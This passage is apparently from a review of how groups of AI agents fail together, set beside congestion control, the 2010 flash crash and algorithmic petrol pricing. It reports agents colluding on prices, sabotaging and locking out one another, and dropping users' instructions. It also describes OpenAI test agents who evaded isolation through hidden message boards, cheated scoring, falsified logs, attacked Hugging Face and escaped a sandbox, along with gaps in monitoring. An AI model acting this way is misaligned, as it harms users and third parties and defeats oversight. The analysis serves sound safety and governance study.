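Anthropic also saw copies of one model act alike without passing anything to one another. In one programming test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave the same name to their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When a group had to create "something impressive", over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

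The consequences are worse when agents compete for a limited resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A single program making 30 requests a second could be harmless, so a test of one agent might not have revealed the problem, as with the copies that all chose the same service.

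Copies of a model may still act alike when they can communicate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that allowed communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut everyone's rewards. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. Most of these examples lack a count of how many runs showed the behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail together.

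In a pricing game, three to eight sellers had the same costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board, so a ban on private messages would not have stopped the matching. The earlier pricing experiments suggest that limiting what sellers can see of rival prices is more promising, though it didn't always work.

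### Groups that fail to pool what they know

A group of agents should decide better than any member could alone if the members fill gaps in each other's knowledge. Anthropic tested this by giving four agents different sets of facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. Facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, and facts given to only one agent favoured the right one. The agents discussed the decision and then voted between the two options.

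Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups on the other models were right 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could interpret the evidence, but the groups failed to pool it. Either agents didn't mention their private facts, or they didn't press them once the others seemed to agree. An operator could try having all agents list their facts before any of them states an opinion.

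In a related test, one agent had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the deciding agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. As the lying increased, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy on the route task, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

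Anthropic points out that the two failures call for opposite corrections. An agent that trusts others less will resist the liar better, but it will also be quicker to dismiss the one colleague who holds the decisive fact. A general instruction to be more sceptical could therefore make the second failure worse.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In Anthropic's last experiment, three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Each copy worked on its own machine, but all three shared the machine that held the program. None of them knew about the others at first. No messaging channel connected them, so they would have appeared unconnected on a map of official channels.

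With every model tested, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguised their own programs. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours. A truce ended 98% of the runs with Mythos 5. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked out the rest or never settled.

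More capable models did not use less force. The two Mythos models often locked the others out first, then undid this and negotiated. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. The agreement ended the damage, but two of the three users still didn't get what they had asked for, and no human had approved the choice.

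A game theorist would describe this as a conflict in which no outcome satisfies everyone, and more messages or a different network cannot change that. A designer could avoid the fight by letting only one agent change the shared program at a time and by sending incompatible instructions to a person before work starts.

### Mixing models and correlated errors

One response to shared flaws is to use different models. Whether this helps depends on how often the models fail on the same items, and neither Anthropic nor Kim and colleagues measured that. Anthropic tested only Claude models, but Kim and colleagues built 13 mixed teams for the web research tasks, which gives some indirect evidence.

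Seven of those teams had an orchestrator, and on average they scored 12.6 percentage points below a team made up entirely of the stronger model. The six debating teams scored 2 points above, but with 100 questions a difference that small could easily be chance. A mixed team can also do badly because its weaker member gives poor instructions, so a low score doesn't show whether the models make the same errors. Only one of the 13 teams combined models from different companies. The paper also gives conflicting results for one Claude team, which beats the all-strong team by 42% to 32% in one place and trails it by one point in another.

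These results give reason not to assume that a mixed team will be better, but they do not measure how correlated the models' errors are. To measure that, an operator would have to give both models the same questions and count how many both get wrong, as with the checkers discussed earlier.

### Spare parts make decentralised control harder

Redundancy can also create a coordination problem for the agents that manage it. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents to inspect and repair a deteriorating system, one agent per part. These agents were not language models. The systems had at most four parts, so the researchers could calculate a nearly optimal central plan and measure how far the agents fell short of it.

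When all four parts had to work, the agents' average loss was 0.3%. When any one working part was enough, the loss rose to 10.3%, and even the best learning method lost 6.3%. The agents still did better than optimised rules of thumb. They all shared one reward, so this loss, unlike the price of anarchy, does not come from selfishness.

A small example shows how spare parts can cause the difficulty. Suppose two parts are worn, a repair costs 1, and the system fails at a cost of 10 unless at least one part is repaired. A central planner repairs one part and pays 1. Two identical agents that must decide separately do best if each repairs with probability 0.9. They often fix both parts, so they pay 1.8 on average for repairs. Neither acts in 1% of cases, which adds an average failure cost of 0.1 and brings the total to 1.9.

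A rule that the first agent always does the repair would bring the cost back to 1. But when a system's parts wear at different rates, the best part to repair changes over time, so a fixed rule would sometimes choose the wrong one.

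## Records of deployed systems

The classical tools have a much longer record outside the laboratory than language-model agents do. Their clearest success is the rule that computers on the Internet use to decide how fast to send data.

### The sending rule that ended congestion collapse

In October 1986, data transfer between two sites in Berkeley, California, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson and Karels (1988) blamed the way computers responded to delay. When a packet of data was late, the sender assumed it was lost and sent another copy. The copies lengthened the queues, which made more packets late, until the links were carrying mostly duplicates.

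Jacobson and Karels changed the senders' software and left the network as it was. Under their rule, each sender limits how many packets it has in transit, without being told how busy the network is. It raises the limit by about one packet per round trip while all its packets arrive, and roughly halves it when one goes missing.

Suppose a sender has w packets in transit and loses each with probability p. It loses pw packets per round trip on average, and each loss lowers its limit by w/2. The limit stops drifting when this equals the gain of one packet:

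1 = pw × w/2, so w = √(2/p)

At 2% loss the sender keeps 10 packets in transit, and at 0.5% it keeps 20. It behaves like an agent that buys less as the price rises, with the loss rate as the price. A decade later, Kelly, Low and others showed that rules of this kind solve the resource-sharing problem described earlier. The sender acts as if its utility from sending at rate x were −2/(T²x), where T is its round-trip time. Nobody chose this utility function, which was implicit in the code. One consequence of it is that a connection with twice the round-trip time gets half the rate at the same loss.

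The rule worked partly because every sender could measure lost packets and had the same simple goal of getting data through. It also helped that most senders ran nearly the same code. Berkeley gave its software away, other suppliers copied it, and in 1989 the Internet's standard for connected computers made the rule compulsory. Users could have gained by refusing to slow down, but they complied because the rule was built into their operating system's networking code, which few people rewrite.

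Shared code also had a drawback. When a full router dropped packets from many senders at once, they all slowed down and then sped up together. *Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1993) proposed that routers drop a few packets at random before the queue filled, so that senders would slow down at different times. Copies of a language model that all choose the same service need a similar remedy.

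The history has no comparison case, and America's research backbone also moved to much faster lines in 1988, which would have relieved congestion for a while under any rule. The Internet's growth since then is strong evidence that congestion control works, but it doesn't show how much senders' rules can differ before it stops working. Newer rules, such as Google's BBR, don't treat every lost packet as a reason to slow down, and in some conditions they take more than an equal share of capacity when competing with senders that do.

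### The flash crash and a five-second pause

Automated traders on 6 May 2010 also followed fixed rules, but nobody had designed those rules to work together. According to the two American market regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, one investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

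High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of these contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The volume looked like demand, so the selling program sped up. The contract's price fell more than 5% in under five minutes.

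Control theory describes this kind of feedback. If each contract sold leads to g contracts of trading in the next minute, the loop multiplies sales by 0.09g, so sales keep growing if g exceeds about 11. The regulators didn't report g, so the calculation shows how such a rule could cause runaway selling, but not that this loop alone caused the crash.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied records of every trade in that contract on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classed 16 of the 15,422 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The market failed even though these traders' behaviour was stationary and a test on an ordinary day would have described it correctly.

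The futures exchange had an automatic circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices are about to move too far. It halted the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Many individual shares had no such protection. In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from recent values, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker.

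The timing suggests that the pause helped by interrupting the loop long enough for people and programs to place new orders, but nobody can test this by rerunning the afternoon without it. The cause of the crash is also disputed. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had been placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on that day. American prosecutors later charged him, and he pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists still disagree about how much his orders mattered.

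Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Pausing one share can disrupt trading in others, because traders can't easily price a fund while some of the shares in it have stopped trading.

### Petrol margins after stations adopt algorithms

Price-setting software at German petrol stations caused harm more slowly. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had unusually complete data because German stations must report every price change to a public authority. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals.

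Stations choose whether to adopt, and those that do may differ in other ways from those that don't. To address this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption by the rest of its brand. The percentages below are from the 2020 version of their study.

| Local market | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No significant change |
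| Two stations, both adopt | About 28% higher |
| All markets with competitors | About 9% higher |

On a margin of 8 cents a litre, 28% is a little over 2 cents. If the gain had come only from software that tracked costs and demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too. The theory of repeated games fits the pattern better, since a station can keep its price high only if its rival does the same.

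Margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. A regulator that ran a six-month trial would probably have approved the software. The researchers never saw the code, so although the algorithms may have been slowly learning not to undercut each other, station owners could also have changed the settings.

The reporting law may have made matters worse. It was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also shows each station its rivals' current prices. In the laboratory markets described earlier, hiding rivals' current prices roughly halved the price index. No one has tested this in Germany, where hiding prices from stations would also hide them from drivers.

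### How much production agents pass on

Records of language-model agents at work are newer and more limited. In the single-author preprint *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) examines how much of what helper agents find reaches the final answer. The paper combines three existing sets of records, and its main figures come from different sets.

In the model, agents form a tree. Those at the bottom each discover one finding, and every agent above summarises what it receives and passes the summary up. An agent that receives b items keeps any one of them with probability

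r(b) = C × b^(−δ)

C is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone, and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as items compete for attention. If one agent reads all N findings, the expected number that survive, called the yield, is N × C × N^(−δ), or C × N^(1−δ). Now suppose there are 100 findings and two tiers, with ten agents reading ten findings each and a top agent reading their ten summaries. Each finding has to survive twice, so the yield is 100 × (C × 10^(−δ))², which equals C² × 100^(1−δ). With k tiers of equal width, it is

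yield = C^k × N^(1−δ)

The crowding penalty is the same however the designer arranges the agents, because several small penalties multiply to one large one. Each extra tier only adds another factor of C, which can't exceed 1, so smaller contexts never increase the yield in this model.

The estimate of C is 57%, with a 95% interval of 53–62%. It comes from 550 cases, in 600 records of research agents, where a search returned a single result. A result counted as surviving if the agent's next turn mentioned it. This measures an agent's attention to a search result, not a summary that one agent wrote for another, and it counts a useless result that the agent rightly ignored as a loss. The estimate of δ, from the same records, is 0.34.

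Tiers also require instructions. If μ is the chance that an instruction from one agent to another leads to the intended work, the yield falls by a further factor of μ for each tier after the first. The estimate is 94%, so about one brief in sixteen goes off target. It comes from 1,012 annotated benchmark runs, not from production, and essentially one software framework supplies the evidence. With these values and 100 findings, the model gives:

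| Tiers | Findings that survive, summaries only | Findings that survive, including lost briefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The result depends heavily on the formula for r(b), which fits part of the paper's data poorly. For a batch of ten results, the formula predicts that an agent keeps 26%, but agents mentioned 35% in their next turns. If both tiers kept 35%, a two-tier team would deliver about 12 of 100 findings even after losing some briefs, about as many as the formula gives for one agent. This comparison mixes two measures, since an agent may mention a result and never use it. Even so, it means that the halving per tier is not an established loss.

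A hierarchy can still protect the top agent from errors. If 2% of the items it reads are wrong, the chance that it reads no errors is 13% with 100 findings and 82% with ten summaries. But the model assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding, and that one error ruins the whole task. Both assumptions are doubtful, and He acknowledges the second.

The third result comes from 743,819 production tool calls by two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex. Only 563 of 7,244 working sessions, or 7.8%, started a helper agent. Agents that delegated usually did so early. Each doubling of the material in an agent's context multiplied the odds of delegating at a given moment by 0.97, so agents did not delegate more as their contexts filled.

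Two simpler analyses of the same records gave large effects in opposite directions. One counted the helpers' work as part of the session's size, which made delegating sessions look large, while the other counted only the work before the first delegation, which made them look small. The better analysis uses only what had happened before each decision. It can still mislead, because sessions that run long without delegating may be ones that would never have delegated. It also does not show whether delegating later would have produced better work.

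### Agents that were supposed to work alone

OpenAI's internal tests in July 2026 give the most detailed record so far of language-model agents forming a network of their own. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

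The intended map showed no links between the agents. Its spectral radius is therefore zero, and the infection model predicts that any error will die out, however easily agents would pass it on. But a message board links its users in the same way as the shared file in the earlier example. If all 1,200 agents read everything, the spectral radius is 1,199, and at a recovery rate of 30% per step an idea can spread even if each contact passes it on only about once in 4,000 times. The agents didn't read everything, so the actual spectral radius was lower. OpenAI could not have found this risk by any calculation from the intended map, because the agents were linked through a service that the map treated as equipment.

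Contagion wasn't the only cause. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so many agents were stuck for the same reason before they communicated. Most of the activity also came from copies of one research model. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack. The record doesn't show how many followed the others and how many would have reacted the same way alone.

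Game theory explains less. The agents wanted to pass the test, but many had already obtained the required answer by cheating and wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got it. The attack was largely an attempt to learn about that program, and it did not improve their scores. An analyst who knew only the actual payoffs would have expected these agents to stop. Some agents also risked ruining their own tasks to get information for the group. Self-interest may explain part of this risk-taking, because other agents believed they had already disqualified themselves and so had less to lose. A few agents refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical.

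OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service after an outage. The rebuild incidentally erased the board, but agents had made a new one by 8 July. In the infection model's terms, OpenAI had restarted the agents' environment without removing their tendency to create links.

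OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that on 27 June, before the attack, staff investigating an alert found agents using the service as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not understand the board's significance, and OpenAI did not detect the later intrusion until 19 July. It had not switched on its monitors of the agents' written reasoning for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it used after the incident would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

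The outside investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential details. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they used AI agents to analyse them, and those agents were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under study had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out having missed larger ones. Such falsification matters for reliability calculations and regret measurements because both start from logs.

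One agent coordinated much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. This suggests the network had hubs, but the record doesn't show whether removing one would have stopped the attack. Activity fell on 12 July after all the coordinators' runs had ended, but many other agents' runs ended at the same time.

### Findings since August 2026

Outside researchers soon found more unplanned links between agents. In September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported about 18,000 posts on the public Internet by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. These agents were working on a different kind of task from the group that attacked Hugging Face, and the researchers think the two groups were separate. If so, agents formed such a network at least twice, which makes a one-off accident a less likely explanation.

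*OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Reuters investigation, describes further sites that agents used between May and July. One researcher found 18 sites, and another group found evidence on 23. The article doesn't give the number of sites on both lists, so the method used earlier to estimate undiscovered software flaws can't be applied here. OpenAI said this activity was far less serious than the Hugging Face breach.

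California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and no court has tested the claims in the case. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI had disclosed 27 such incidents, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

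If both numbers are right, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give details of the rest. A company may be more likely to disclose incidents that outsiders have already noticed, so the missing cases could affect any estimate of risk. Even with a full list, calculating a failure rate would require the number and length of the test runs.

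The complaint also describes an agent that escaped its test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until people intervened. In 2010, by contrast, the futures exchange had a rule that halted trading automatically. Without such a rule, a feedback loop continues until someone acts on the monitor's alert.

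India's computer emergency agency has given a similar timescale, telling Reuters that attacks which used to take days can now do irreparable damage in two or three hours. Report.az's *AI agents hack systems of several companies in India* (2026) relays the statement, in which the agency also said that agents under test had broken into several Indian organisations. The agency named neither the victims nor the companies involved, so outsiders can't tell whether AI companies have already disclosed any of these incidents.

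## What official guidance and engineering proposals recommend

During the attack on Hugging Face, the company ran the systems that the agents broke into but could not stop the agents, whereas OpenAI could. Official guidance has begun to address this division of control. It relies mostly on expert judgement and small experiments, because few organisations have deliberately connected their agents to those of another organisation.

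### Three tiers of shared governance

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the weakest governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept the same terms and use the same infrastructure, as sellers on a marketplace do. In an open environment, no authority covers everyone. A deployment can move between these categories without its owner noticing. For example, a help desk that a company built for human customers is no longer under singular governance once a customer sends an agent instead.

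The table shows what remains of the designer's five levers in each tier.

| Lever | One owner | Shared framework | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and payments | Sets every agent's goal and budget | Sets prices, quotas and liability | Each owner limits its own agents |
| Rules of interaction | Writes every procedure | Sets message formats, definitions and dispute procedures | Voluntary standards |
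| Connections | Adds or cuts any link | Controls links through shared infrastructure | Each owner blocks its own agents' contacts |
| Component standards | Chooses and replaces every model | Can require tests or disclosure for entry | Each owner can refuse agents that lack a standard |
| Monitoring | Can inspect every agent | Sees shared traffic and any logs members provide | Each owner sees its own side |

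A single owner has the most power, but OpenAI's tests show that the owner may still not know which links exist. For single-owner systems, Reid and colleagues suggest fixed message formats, a mix of models, a check of the final result against the original task, and saved states the system can return to. They cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared over 350 models. When two of the models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so a vote among such models can easily confirm an error.

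Mixing models is only a partial remedy. AI Village is a public experiment where agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025, one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked for the list, a Claude model created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

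A federation usually can't replace a member's model, so it depends more on interfaces, identity and liability. Its members have to agree on what each field in a message means, as well as on a common format. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent sends the date 03-07-2026 and the quantity 18. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Each member can also sign the record of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the member to that account, although it doesn't prove that the actions happened. The members' agreement can then specify who pays and how to settle a dispute.

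Some controls work only if the framework makes them compulsory. An organisation that tells its agents to use less of a shared resource will lose out to others that don't, and sellers have little reason to report collusion that raises their profits.

According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation whose agent operates in an open environment can either restrict it to a narrow task or let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. The second option needs public registers of identity and reputation, which are not yet widely available. It is also vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one agent poses as many, much as a single owner with two accounts could defeat the VCG auction. One proposed defence is to allow each person only one root credential, from which all their agents' identities must derive.

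Reid and colleagues consulted industry and reviewed published research, but they don't prescribe controls or recommend policies. Many of the controls for a single owner are established software practice. The evidence for the other two tiers comes largely from simulations, studies of older kinds of algorithms, and security demonstrations.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework recommends that organisations limit risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help users act responsibly. Reid and colleagues list it among guidance on single agents. Its advice is most useful to companies that can set their own agents' permissions and approval points. The Australian report also covers who can act when an agent they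 interact with belongs to someone else.

The two documents also place different weight on human approval. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can make decisions faster than people can review them, and that tired reviewers start approving by reflex. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload and slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches. An organisation that follows Singapore's advice on accountability could use this test to check whether its approval points work.

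### Hazard analysis without failure probabilities

Nancy Leveson, who showed with John Knight that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Reliability engineering starts with parts that fail, but analysts use STPA to look for inadequate control, which can cause an accident even when every part works as specified. Leveson and John Thomas describe the method in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

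Suppose two purchasing agents, one for office supplies and one for computing, share a monthly budget of $10,000. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is that the company can't pay for something it needs. The hazard is that orders exceed the budget.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what information comes back. A manager sets the budget, the agents place orders, and a ledger tells both agents the balance. The ledger changes only when a supplier confirms an order, which can take an hour.
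3. Find unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could cause the hazard if a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. One unsafe action is to place a $6,000 order when the other agent has already committed $6,000.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could happen. Both agents might read a balance of $10,000 and order at once, for a total of $12,000. Or one agent might take a late confirmation for a failed order and place it again.

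Each agent may have followed its instructions, so the design has to change. The ledger must set money aside before an order goes out. After the first order reserves $6,000, only $4,000 remains, and the ledger rejects the second order. The ledger must also detect repeated orders to prevent duplicates.

These steps don't require a failure probability, because the analyst asks only whether the design permits the hazard. The new rule prevents simultaneous orders however often they would have happened. Not needing a probability is useful for language-model agents, whose failure rates may change when the prompt or model version changes. The method also doesn't assume that agents fail independently.

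However, STPA doesn't rank the scenarios it finds. A designer who finds forty and can fix only ten needs another way to judge which are likely. The control structure also has to be complete. A diagram of OpenAI's tests would have omitted the message board unless the analyst had asked where else agents could leave text.

Engineers have used STPA in aviation, car design and nuclear power. Leveson and Thomas, who promote the method, report that it found scenarios that older methods missed, but finding more scenarios doesn't prove that it prevents more accidents. Most of this experience also comes from systems in which engineers had specified the controllers in detail.

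### Scenarios for a power grid and a welfare system

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, covers harms that arise from interaction between agents and could affect a large part of society. These include sudden failures, such as a blackout, and slow damage, such as growing political polarisation.

One scenario is a smart grid in which AI agents trade and manage electricity at several levels. It contains four patterns:

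- trading agents follow one another and make prices volatile;
- agents keep prices high without an explicit agreement;
- different kinds of agents interact and produce chaotic markets;
- agents develop their own way of communicating.

The other scenario concerns social welfare, where interacting agents could end up scoring people although nobody set out to build a scoring system.

Darius and colleagues also created Agentology, a graphical notation with two types of diagram that show how agents are connected and how patterns of behaviour arise. They sort these patterns using an existing classification of emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole system that nobody could deduce from its parts. A shared notation could help a grid operator and its suppliers notice that they have assumed different links between agents. As with STPA, the diagrams omit any link that nobody thinks to draw.

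The scenarios are based on published work, so they describe what could happen but not how often. Two of the patterns have appeared elsewhere: price matching in Anthropic's pricing game and unplanned communication in OpenAI's tests. Neither involved a power grid, where physical limits and market rules might weaken or worsen these effects.

### Control theory, evolving norms and measurement

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) proposes making formal control theory central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier argues that much current safety research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise. The paper divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware through training and outputs to groups of agents and society. Each layer would give the next a stated guarantee, such as a limit on how strongly it amplifies a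 disturbance.

Because language models are stochastic, Perrier prefers guarantees that hold with high probability over absolute guarantees. In the paper's toy example, a controller adjusts a model's parameters during training to keep a safety score near a target. The score is a known linear function of the parameters plus random noise.

A simpler calculation shows what such a guarantee can offer. Suppose each correction halves the gap between the score and its target, and then random noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts the score. In the long run, the gap has a standard deviation of 1.15, so the score is within 3 units of the target about 99% of the time. If a new version doubles the noise, the figure falls to 81%. Even at 99%, about 12 of an operator's 1,200 agents would be out of range at any moment, on average.

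The equations are hard to get. Nobody has shown that a real model's safety follows a linear formula with stable noise. A marketplace also can't adjust the parameters of its members' models, so it can't use most of Perrier's lower layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* that existing frameworks are too rigid. They say game theory and multi-agent learning scale badly and usually assume fixed goals, predefined relationships and coordination rules designed in advance. Cars from different manufacturers and energy systems from different owners will not share such a design. The researchers want agents to adjust their goals, form coalitions and develop norms through feedback from one another.

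Their framework starts with simple protocols. To discourage hoarding, for example, an agent's goal becomes its original goal minus a penalty proportional to how much it hoards. This works like the charge on service B, except that agents can revise the protocol as they learn. They describe how a protocol P changes with the equation

rate of change of P = −γ × (P − P*)

where P* is the equilibrium protocol and γ sets the speed. With a positive γ and a fixed P*, any gap shrinks by half every 0.69/γ units of time. The equation therefore assumes that protocols settle and doesn't explain why they would. Li and colleagues acknowledge that protocols may never converge.

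Perrier's controller needs a fixed target, while Li and colleagues want agents to be able to change their own targets. The experiments support Li and colleagues' criticism of fixed objectives better than their remedy. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, changes in wording alone altered the agents' opening moves, so fixed objectives are a poor assumption. But Li and colleagues overstate how static the older theory is, since Roughgarden's bounds cover agents whose behavior never settles. Agents that organize themselves may also neglect the people they work for, as in the contest between Anthropic's agents. If agents can also change their goals, a designer has no fixed standard for judging the result.

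Rodriguez, Bairy and colleagues, in *Engineering the Next Generation of Multi-Agent Systems*, report a more cautious view from a 2025 workshop. They argue that more capable models don't by themselves solve old engineering problems and may amplify them, so learning agents need an underlying framework that can be verified. When participants voted on open challenges, the top three were modelling the environment (eight votes), explaining agents' behaviour (seven) and communication (six). The participants were self-selected, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, and there were too few votes to show much about the wider field.

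The Cooperative AI Foundation describes research it would like to fund in *The Science of Agent Networks*, which calls understanding populations of agents a foundational scientific challenge. The foundation wants models and metrics that predict how a group's abilities and weaknesses vary with its size, its mix of agents and the connections between them, including any point where behaviour changes abruptly. It also wants tests for dangerous abilities or goals that appear only in groups, and prefers work that combines theory with realistic experiments.

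The Cooperative AI Foundation's approach differs from Perrier's programme mainly in where it begins. Perrier argues that control theory is useful even where a layer is hard to formalise, because it can estimate how uncertain control is. The Foundation treats the relationship between individual agents and group outcomes as something researchers still have to discover. Xie and colleagues' results are a good reason to measure the whole group. Transmission varied so much with how the agents were connected that a controller designed for a chain could be badly wrong for a fully connected team.

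But measurement can also make control possible. For example, a designer could set a control rule using a program like the one Bichler and colleagues used to imitate the summary agents. The foundation doesn't ask other work to wait for better measurements, so the two programmes can proceed together.

### A constitution for a building

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes a design that relies less on predicting the agents. The design is for buildings where agents from different suppliers represent owners, tenants, operators and the power grid. The parties can change ordinary rules by logged consent, but changing an entrenched rule requires notice, the consent of every class of party and approval by a person. A separate program, the verifier, checks each command against both kinds of rule before it reaches any equipment.

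Individual bargains need rules above them partly because bargaining has limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no mechanism can in general secure every worthwhile trade while keeping both sides willing to take part and using no outside money. Landlords and tenants who negotiate over insulation face a similar problem, and the paper treats a public subsidy as a way to supply that outside money. A bargain can also harm occupants who took no part in it.

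The paper works through an example set on a summer afternoon. At 13:20, the grid's agent offers to pay an office building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts between 14:00 and 16:00. The building has 60 seconds to answer. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26 degrees Celsius, though the tenants' agent may relax the upper limit by one degree. An entrenched rule forbids temperatures above 28 degrees in occupied rooms.

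| | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in demand | 150 kW | 120 kW |
| Change to cooling | Chilled water 3 degrees warmer | Chilled water 2 degrees warmer, after extra cooling from 13:30 |
| Highest predicted temperature | 27.5 degrees | 26.9 degrees |
| With the 1-degree safety margin | 28.5 degrees | 27.9 degrees |
| Verifier's decision | Refuse | Accept |

The operator's agent aimed for 150 kilowatts because the payment rises with the reduction. The verifier rejected the plan within 19 seconds and gave its reasons, and the building committed to a revised plan at 13:20:47. The operator could have appealed the rejection to human auditors, who would have examined the verifier's record of past errors. The verifier does not block commands over carbon emissions, because one event matters little and the forecasts are less certain. The system checks emissions against meter readings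 afterwards and penalizes repeated excess.

This design doesn't require agents to have fixed objectives or respond predictably. The verifier needs a model of the building's temperature, which follows known physics, and it can block an unsafe command regardless of why the agent proposed it. A payment system could similarly enforce a spending limit, but checking whether a message is misleading would be much harder.

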